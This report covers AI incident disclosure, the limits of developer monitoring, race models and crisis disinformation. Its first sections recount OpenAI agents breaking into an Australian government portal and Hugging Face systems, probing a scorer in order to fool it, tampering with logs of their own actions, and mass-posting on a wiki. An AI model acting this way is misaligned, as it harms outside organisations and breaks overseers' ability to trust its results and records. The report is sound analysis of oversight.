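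On 26 June, METR cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its models in internal use as one reason for reassurance. About a week earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into the Australian government portal, which OpenAI did not discover until August. The day after METR's post, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in a security test, and staff let the test continue. METR's reasoning was fair given what it knew, but the monitoring was less effective than it appeared from outside.

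### Finding out what has already happened

Incidents can reveal what tests miss, but only if people hear about them. A developer may not notice that its system has done something wrong, or may notice but be slow to say so. Better monitoring would help with the first problem but not the second.

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both made such disclosures in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says that Anthropic made its announcement on 30 July and that the tests began in April. Google's case is the least documented. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reports in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies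 during a security test in May. It describes this as the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's tests had begun in April.

The table lists these incidents and another in which OpenAI agents filled an abandoned wiki with posts. A dash stands for a missing date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When others were told | Time to find out | Further time to tell |
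|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | from April | – | 30 July (public) | – | – |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | by 12 August | 10 September (agency), 24 September (public) | up to 54 days | at least 29 days to the agency |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July (public) | 12 days from the start | 1 day |
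| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | – | – | 4 September, by outside researchers | – | – |

The Australian case combines both kinds of delay. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered, without permission, a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it discovered this only because it reviewed old activity after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age, drawing on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Australian government hadn't noticed the break-in either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised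 an investigation would look into why.

OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before it told the agency that runs the portal. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Speed and accuracy do conflict here, but OpenAI could have quickly and truthfully told the agency, "our agent got into your system and we are still investigating."

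The warning was delayed further after OpenAI emailed it to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. They first saw it almost 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the mailbox also attracted hoaxes. The agency took until 15 September to confirm that the security flaw was real. Information Age found that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email. The stakes were low because the portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen patients' records, but a warning about a more dangerous system might have been delayed in the same way.

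Hugging Face discovered the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

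OpenAI told the public promptly once it knew, but it could have known much earlier. Axios reports that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before the alert of 27 June. After that alert, on-call staff investigated and decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

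This may look worse in hindsight than it was. OpenAI's staff presumably deal with many alerts, and most of them may be false, like most flags from the regulator's good test. To judge their decision fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Still, the monitoring tool did produce a warning in June, and the people who read it didn't recognise how serious it was.

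In the wiki case, OpenAI failed to disclose what its agents had done. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged, the day after the researchers published, that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. OpenAI promised rules for reporting such behaviour and published them on 16 September together with six reports.

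The Medicare break-in wasn't among the six, although OpenAI had emailed the Australian agency six days before. Tom's Hardware attributes this to the rules, which put cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It makes sense to keep quiet about a security flaw until someone has fixed it, but the public may wait longest to hear about the incidents that affect outsiders.

These cases don't show how common such incidents are. Hugging Face had a security team that caught the intruder, the wiki kept a history of its edits, and the Medicare case turned up in a review prompted by another incident. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 may mean that AI systems were misbehaving more, or that more companies had started looking for misbehavior. Nobody knows how many incidents left no trace, so the table gives only a minimum count.

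### Did the information change anything?

Much of this record is discouraging, but a great deal of information was released. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the attackers within a day of finding the evidence. It hired outside security advisers and gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, including their step-by-step reasoning. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the two groups published 91 pages of their own, as Forlini describes. METR said this set an excellent precedent for independent investigation.

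The outside investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. OpenAI first announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The two versions call for different precautions. If the agents had only wanted the solutions, developers could concentrate on keeping the solutions secure, but agents that try to deceive a scorer make test results themselves less trustworthy. The agents had also tampered with logs of their own actions, so investigators can't assume that such logs are accurate.

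However, OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings of May and June and the week in which OpenAI failed to realise that its own agents were to blame. Outsiders have therefore examined what the agents did, but the public depends on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

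The incident also changed decisions. OpenAI paused training of Astra, its next major model, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to reporting quoted in the newsletter thezvi. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a good time to slow down". Axios reported in late August that the company was also delaying Astra's release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the larger run went ahead on 28 August. The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

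OpenAI's behaviour in June and August gives some support to the idea that good information makes people act more carefully, as Finnveden's argument about unforced errors would predict. In June, OpenAI had signs of trouble and carried on. By August it had clear evidence and slowed down, but there was also a victim and a great deal of bad publicity, and either might have been enough to make it pause. Altman also attributed the pause to unreleased models showing "various degrees of misalignment". That information was private, so on his account OpenAI was responding to more than public pressure. The company had earlier stopped using its long-running model for a time, also because of failures it had observed internally.

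The decision of 27 June may be the most informative. Stopping a single test sets a company back much less than delaying a product, so competition with other companies is a poor explanation for why staff let it run. More likely, they didn't understand what they were seeing, in which case better information might have prevented the attack. But this is one case, and the evidence for it comes mostly from OpenAI. The pauses were also short. A company that stops for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident might not stop for a year if it believed a rival was about to overtake it.

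## Does poor intelligence about rivals make an AI race more dangerous?

A company or government that fears being overtaken by a rival rarely knows how far along the rival is. Governments use spies, satellites and analysts to gather and assess intelligence about this. In the best-known model of an AI race, better intelligence makes the race more dangerous, even though it could let a country that is well ahead see that it has room to slow down.

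### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

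A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so it can decide the race if µ is small but rarely does if µ is large.

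Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. They start with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

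Similar reasoning applies when teams know only their own capability, x, and when they know everyone's. In the latter case, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
| Only their own | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
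| Everybody's | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) |

The formulas for the risk of disaster apply while µ is too small for any team to reach complete safety. Above that point, the risk is zero for teams that know nothing. For teams that know only their own capability, it is (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n). For teams that know everything, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n).

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 know neither their own capability nor each other's, both choose a safety of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If team A instead knows that its own capability is 1.2 but knows nothing about team B, it chooses a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster if it wins is 40%.

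If both capabilities are public, how safe A can be depends on B's capability. If B's capability is 0.2, A has a lead of 1 and can take every precaution without falling behind. If B's capability is 1.1, A's lead is only 0.1. B could then score 1.1 by abandoning all precautions, and A could match that only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which would make the chance of disaster 90%.

The next table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

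| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or merely make its victory more dangerous, so it stays fairly cautious. Knowledge removes this doubt, and teams that know only their own capability cut corners if they are weak. A weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, so with two teams and a large µ, the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µ². Teams that know everything cut corners whenever the race is close, however capable they are, and that risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

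For the same reason, adding competitors can raise or lower the risk, depending on what teams know about each other. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22% if capabilities are public, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

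The most striking result, that total ignorance is safest, has little practical use. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of total ignorance in 2013 on the grounds that research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their own models constantly and can compare them with their competitors' released ones. The realistic choice is between developers knowing only their own position and knowing everyone's, and neither is safer in every row of the table. Public knowledge is somewhat safer in one row, barely worse in another, and about twice as dangerous in the other two.

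### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that the highest score shouldn't always win. Research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes gets there first. They keep most of the earlier model, with two states in place of n teams, but make victory a matter of probability. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then state i beats state j with probability

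exp(m × k_i) / (exp(m × k_i) + exp(m × k_j)).

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if m = 1 and 95% of the time if m = 6. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety then greatly raises the chance of victory. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In the example they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about m = 6. Capability there ranges from 0 to 1.44, so public knowledge is more dangerous only if a lead of about a third of that range makes victory almost certain.

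Luck changes the result because two states that know they are well matched gain little from cutting corners if chance will largely decide the winner. When capabilities are public, a weak state still knows that it is far behind, so it has less reason to gamble. If capabilities were private, the same state might take large risks in a race it had almost no hope of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when a field is young and rises as the path to success becomes clear. Publishing what each country can do might therefore reduce the danger early in a race and increase it near the end. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured decisiveness, and the model assumes that both sides know it. A government that wrongly believes the race is nearly over will cut corners as if it were. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about this, and give the excitement over language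 models in 2023 as an example of unfounded hype. At the time, they could cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that such estimates have since fallen swiftly, so the excitement may have been reasonable.

The basic versions of both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests add to the danger, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets less of the benefit. AI probably resembles this version more closely, since companies behind the leader also run hazardous systems. A larger gap between rivals may also make a race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford and colleagues, this happens when enmity is high, whereas a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back from risky technology unless it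 catches up.

### When the estimate is wrong

Teams in these models may lack information, but they never receive false information, as real intelligence agencies sometimes do. Team A in the earlier example has a capability of 1.2. If B's capability is only 0.2 but A's spies report that it is 1.1, A will cut its safety from 1 to 0.1 and accept a 90% chance of disaster in a race it could have won without cutting safety at all. The models' finding that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger doesn't apply here, because A would have been completely safe if it had known the truth.

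Allied fear of a German atomic bomb is the classic example. In 1939 and 1940, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed that a bomb was achievable. By 1944, the Manhattan Project was using 0.4% of American GDP. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter had alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

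This supports the idea that overestimating a rival can start or speed up a race. It is less clear that fear of Germany made the scientists careless. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the decision to go ahead with the first test as an example of putting speed ahead of safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, uses the same episode as a model of restraint. According to the paper, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test proceeded because calculations put the risk below that.

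A mistaken belief about Germany's atomic bomb programme helped to create the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after the Americans knew that no German bomb was coming. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July, while Japan was still fighting.

There are better numbers for the American "missile gap". In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Even if "hundreds" meant only 200, the estimate was fifty times too high.

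Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the American missile build-up as the behaviour of a state that thinks it is behind and can't see its rival's true position. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its capabilities. That would have worked only if the Americans had held back on learning that they were ahead. Fear of a missile gap may well have started the programme, but the Americans went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, and most of that increase came after they learned the truth.

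The case also fits the model badly. Missile counts measure how many weapons each side built, while the model concerns states cutting corners to invent something first. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves treat these as different kinds of race. They also cite the space race as an example of close rivals with public capabilities, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme as one where secrecy kept rivals calm. But they picked only one race for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the examples illustrate the theory more than they test it.

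In the space race, underestimating a rival delayed the competition at first, but the surprise that followed made it more intense. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, partly because officials underrated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States rushed to respond, failed in one attempt that December, and reached orbit in January.

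### What the case for racing assumes about China

Many people who want the United States to race accept that advanced AI is dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) summarize the case for racing before arguing against it. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would at least match the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. Supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, and that national security therefore depends on who gets it first. They also believe that a rival is already racing or soon will be.

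Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters of rapid AI development add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers learn how to control powerful systems mainly by working with them.

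Rendall and colleagues also describe Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on making its AI safe. Such a country is in the position of team A when B is far behind, and the arithmetic of *Racing to the Precipice* supports the argument. But the leader has to know that its lead is large and be willing to use it this way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration is willing. The missile gap is another reason for doubt, since the United States did not slow down even with a tenfold lead.

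Much of the dispute depends on what the rival intends to do. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. If better intelligence lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence to 5%, the same government would hold back.

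The table compares the payoffs, in arbitrary units, that each side of the argument assigns to a state. The last row is calculated from the other four and shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for restraint to have the higher expected payoff.

| | Case for racing | *Against racing to AGI* | *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
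| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint pays if the rival's chance of holding back is | never high enough | 100%, and then only a tie | above 11% |

On the first set of payoffs, intelligence about a rival's intentions is useless, because racing is better whatever the rival does. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, it could change a state's choice. A state should hold back if it puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 20% but race if it puts the chance at 10%, so an error of ten percentage points would be enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

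The middle column supports the case against racing less than it first appears to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from it that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In that column, racing never does worse than restraint, and it does better if there is any chance that the rival will race. They say that readers should give the exact numbers little weight, and their case rests mainly on a further argument, that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. That argument depends on whether the rival notices the restraint and believes it.

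Some evidence suggests that American fears about China's intentions are exaggerated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were free to download. None of this resembles the secrecy of the nuclear race. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative.

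Some of those actors would benefit from a race. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare these companies to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's missile estimate had a similar weakness, since a large Soviet arsenal would help justify a large American one.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence covers only what China does in public. A secret programme could exist behind an open industry, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons work in cities it left off most maps. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The case that China isn't racing is therefore reasonable but provisional, and American behaviour could make it false. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*,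 an essay on the AI Prospects blog, warns that what one side considers sensible hedging can look like aggression to the other.

### How much governments can see

Large AI projects are hard to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* lists the traces one would leave, including data centres, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. It argues that China would be unlikely to overlook an American project close to superintelligence.

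Seeing a building is much easier than judging what the AI inside it can do. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. METR did not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it could test the model and had the developer's help. A foreign agency trying to assess an unreleased model would usually have neither. It might estimate how many chips a rival owns to within a factor of two and still have little idea whether the rival was three months behind or a year ahead.

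In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on several reasoning tests. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. The reaction suggests that many investors and politicians had underestimated Chinese AI, but it is little evidence of what intelligence agencies knew, since they keep most of their estimates secret.

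Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1 model and test it, so its abilities soon became clear. Outsiders had more trouble finding out how much the company had spent, which chips it had used, and how far it had relied on the outputs of American models. Those facts matter more for predicting its next release, because they help outsiders judge whether DeepSeek can make its own breakthroughs or only follow closely behind others.

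Espionage could settle such questions, but it may also narrow the gap between rivals. A spy who copies a model's weights learns exactly what the rival has and gives the spy's own country the same model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. In their model, theft would turn a wide gap into a narrow one, which is the most dangerous position when decisiveness is high.

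### Deterrence that depends on being watched

One proposal for preventing a race relies on rivals being able to see each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If any state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, first through covert means and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper argues that an American superintelligence project in the desert would be "easily observed by satellite" and vulnerable to attack.

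The same paper rejects a voluntary pause in AI development because states couldn't verify compliance and would suspect each other of working in secret. This is hard to reconcile with its case for MAIM. If satellites and spies can detect a forbidden project well enough to sabotage it, they should also be able to do much of the work of verifying a pause, and any secret work that could escape them could also escape sabotage. A defender of MAIM might reply that a treaty needs proof that nobody is cheating, whereas deterrence needs only a good chance of catching a cheat. That is a fair distinction, but it means accepting that some projects will go undetected, which is a serious weakness if a single one is enough to dominate the world.

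Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that states would keep the necessary visibility into each other's AI projects. Better algorithms and chips will reduce the need for enormous data centres, and improvements in distributed computing could spread the work across many sites. AI might also find and fix security flaws so quickly that covert sabotage stopped working, leaving states with only missiles to threaten each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre and considers destroying the building, at the risk of nuclear war.

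The regulator's good test, described earlier, gives an idea of how often this could happen, since about two-thirds of its flags were false. If an agency had the same accuracy and one in twenty of the data centres it watched hid a forbidden project, the same share of its flags would be false, and a government that attacked every flagged site would mostly hit innocent ones.

Such a policy would also depend on estimates of timing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a rival finishes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. For AI, that estimate would rest on judgements of capability, which are the least reliable part of the intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that secrecy might not protect a project. If spies can get in, rivals can steal the work and keep up. Otherwise, rivals may decide that force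 is their only remaining option.

MAIM also requires shared beliefs. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a government will hold back only if it believes its rivals would attack, and it will expect an attack only if it thinks they take superintelligence seriously. A leader who regards superintelligence as science fiction would not be deterred, and might not understand why a foreign power had sabotaged a national laboratory.

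### Capabilities, intentions and safety practice

The race models mainly concern knowledge of capabilities, and on that subject they rightly warn that discovering a hostile rival is level with you can make both of you more reckless. But they don't justify inaccurate intelligence. An agency that exaggerates a rival's strength makes a race look close when it isn't, and the missile gap shows that the error can be enormous.

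Knowledge of a rival's intentions has a different effect, which depends on what those intentions are. If a rival would hold back as long as you did, learning this makes restraint safer for both. If it is determined to win, learning that will probably make you race harder, which is the right response if the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* are correct. Better intelligence about intentions therefore lowers the risk only to the extent that rivals are less aggressive than they appear. The public evidence suggests that this is likely true of China, so poor intelligence about intentions is probably the most harmful kind. It is also hard to correct, because satellites can't observe intentions and a government's assurances are easy to dismiss.

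Armstrong and colleagues leave uncertainty about what rivals do to prevent accidents out of their model, though they mention it in a footnote as a possible refinement. A small extension of the model shows why it could matter. Suppose that two equally capable teams, with e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.8. Each wins half the time, and the winner's AI works 80% of the time, so each team has a 40% chance of success. If one team secretly cuts its safety to 0.7, it is sure to win, and its chance of success rises to 70%. But if the other team sees the cut and matches it before the race ends, each has only a 35% chance of success, down from the original 40%.

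Two teams that could watch each other's precautions and respond quickly would therefore have a reason not to start cutting them, but only if they thought ahead. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach the dangerous equilibrium in practice, with each reducing its safety a little in response to the other's reductions. Teams that only reacted to what they saw could reach it the same way.

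Governments would find safety practices harder to observe than capabilities. They can buy and test a released model, but they often can't see the precautions that matter most, such as how a company monitors its agents, what it does after an alert, and whether it delays a release when a test goes badly. In 2026 outsiders learned about OpenAI's precautions largely because OpenAI published reports after those precautions had failed. A foreign rival has much less reason to publish such a report, and its competitors would have less reason to believe it.

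## Could false information in a crisis help start a war?

A government can misjudge a rival's AI programme for years before it acts on the mistake. In a military crisis, it may have days to work out what is happening, or minutes if missiles seem to be on their way. That leaves less time for a false report to spread, but also less time to check it.

Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, argued in a March 2026 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, that AI makes this problem worse. He points out that large language models can produce enormous volumes of text, and increasingly images and video, and that they take little skill to use, so many more people can produce such content. His concern covers lies as well as provocative content, distractions, and true statements that mislead.

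### How a fake could reach a decision

False content first has to reach someone with influence. It might appear on social media, where journalists and politicians see it, or in the material that intelligence agencies collect. The Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, an excerpt from Lin's essay, mentions deepfakes, fabricated eyewitness accounts, synthetic intelligence feeds and manipulated satellite data.

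Analysts must treat a plausible lead as possibly real until they have checked it, so many fakes can do harm even if analysts end up believing none of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can check 50 reports a day and receives 50, of which 5 are real warnings. It finds all 5. If someone adds 450 convincing fakes a day and the team picks reports at random, it will check only a tenth of them and find, on average, one real warning every two days. Agencies do better than chance because they know which sources to trust, but fakes can still cause missed warnings as well as false alarms.

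In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 in an age of social media. President Kennedy spent days deliberating with his advisers before he told the world about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Today he might not have had those days, because outside investigators such as Bellingcat could have been working on the same story. In that scenario, Kennedy loses time to deliberate because accurate information comes out too early for him.

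Fakes could also confuse signalling, in which nuclear-armed states use public statements and visible movements of their forces to show rivals what they intend. In his *Introduction* to the magazine issue containing Lin's essay, Drollette (2026) lists the destabilising of these signals among his main concerns. A fabricated threat could look real, and a leader who had learned to doubt every video might dismiss a genuine offer to back down.

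### A hypothetical crisis during a NATO exercise

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lin's three hypothetical scenarios concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) used similar settings six years earlier, plus one involving India and Pakistan.

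The NATO case is the easiest to follow because military exercises look like preparations for war. The following version relies on the mechanisms Lin describes, but its details are invented for this report.

1. NATO holds a large exercise near Russia's border. It has announced the exercise, but the troop movements look much as they would before a real attack.
2. Someone posts an AI-made video in which a NATO general tells officers that the exercise is cover for a strike. Automated accounts spread it, together with fabricated satellite images of missile launchers leaving their bases.
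3. Russian analysts doubt the video. However, the images seem to support it, and several news sites report both. The analysts don't yet know that everything came from one source.
4. The Russian president demands a briefing before they have finished. They tell him that the reports are unconfirmed, but television commentators are already asking why he has done nothing.
5. He moves some mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases so that a surprise attack could not destroy them. He means this as a precaution.
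6. American satellites photograph the missiles. The photographs are accurate, and the United States puts its own forces on higher alert.
7. NATO's secretary general releases a video message to say that the exercise is only an exercise. Russian officials have spent the day looking at fakes and don't trust it.

Exposing the original video as false would not end the crisis, because each side now has the other's real forces to worry about. A collision between two aircraft would be far more dangerous than a week earlier.

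But events could go differently at many points in this story. The president could wait a day, or telephone Washington. If each of the last five steps had a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen only about one time in 400 after such a video appeared, which is less likely than detailed stories tend to feel.

### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

Disinformation about nuclear weapons has already appeared in the war in Ukraine. According to CSIS's *Six Days in October*, Russian state media reported in late October 2022 that Ukraine had almost finished a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material, and could use it to accuse Russia of a nuclear attack. Russian defence minister Sergei Shoigu telephoned NATO defence ministers about the claim, and Russia's UN ambassador demanded a Security Council meeting. Bunn (2022), in *Russia's "dirty bomb"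 disinformation, annotated*, writes that there was never any evidence for the claim. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)* adds that an International Atomic Energy Agency investigation refuted it.

Polina Sinovets analyses the episode in the same issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as Lin's essay. According to Drollette's summary, she argues that Vladimir Putin wanted to justify in advance a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon, one designed for the battlefield. Russia was trying, and at first failing, to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from the Kherson region across the Dnipro River. Putin hoped to frighten Ukraine and its allies out of destroying that force. According to the Bulletin's summary, she concludes that the world was very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis.

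Analysts quoted in AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022) instead saw Russia's claims as an attempt to stoke fear, or simply as a distraction. But the danger that autumn still seems to have been serious. Bill Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a "genuine risk" of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons, according to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*.

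The case supports only part of Lin's argument, because the key governments weren't fooled. The United States, France and Britain rejected Russia's claim in a joint statement that same weekend. Even so, Hennigan (2022) reported fresh fears in Washington that Putin was about to escalate. Officials there took the false accusation against Ukraine as a sign that Russia wanted an excuse to do so. Their inference was reasonable, and it would have been just as alarming if everyone had known the claim was false.

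AI also seems to have mattered little. Drollette writes that Putin used deepfakes in the campaign, but the defence minister made the accusation by telephone, which didn't require AI. The claim carried weight because of who made it and when. Russia repeated the accusation in February 2026, and this time the foreign ministry's spokeswoman added that Ukraine was considering full nuclear weapons. This version was more extreme but seems to have caused less alarm. The Arms Control Association notes that the most senior Russian officials did not take it up, and that Russia had not recently suffered major defeats, as it had in 2022.

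### Riots and other emergencies

In February 2026, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a report on AI and false information in emergencies. According to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, the report counts at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related information threats played a significant role.

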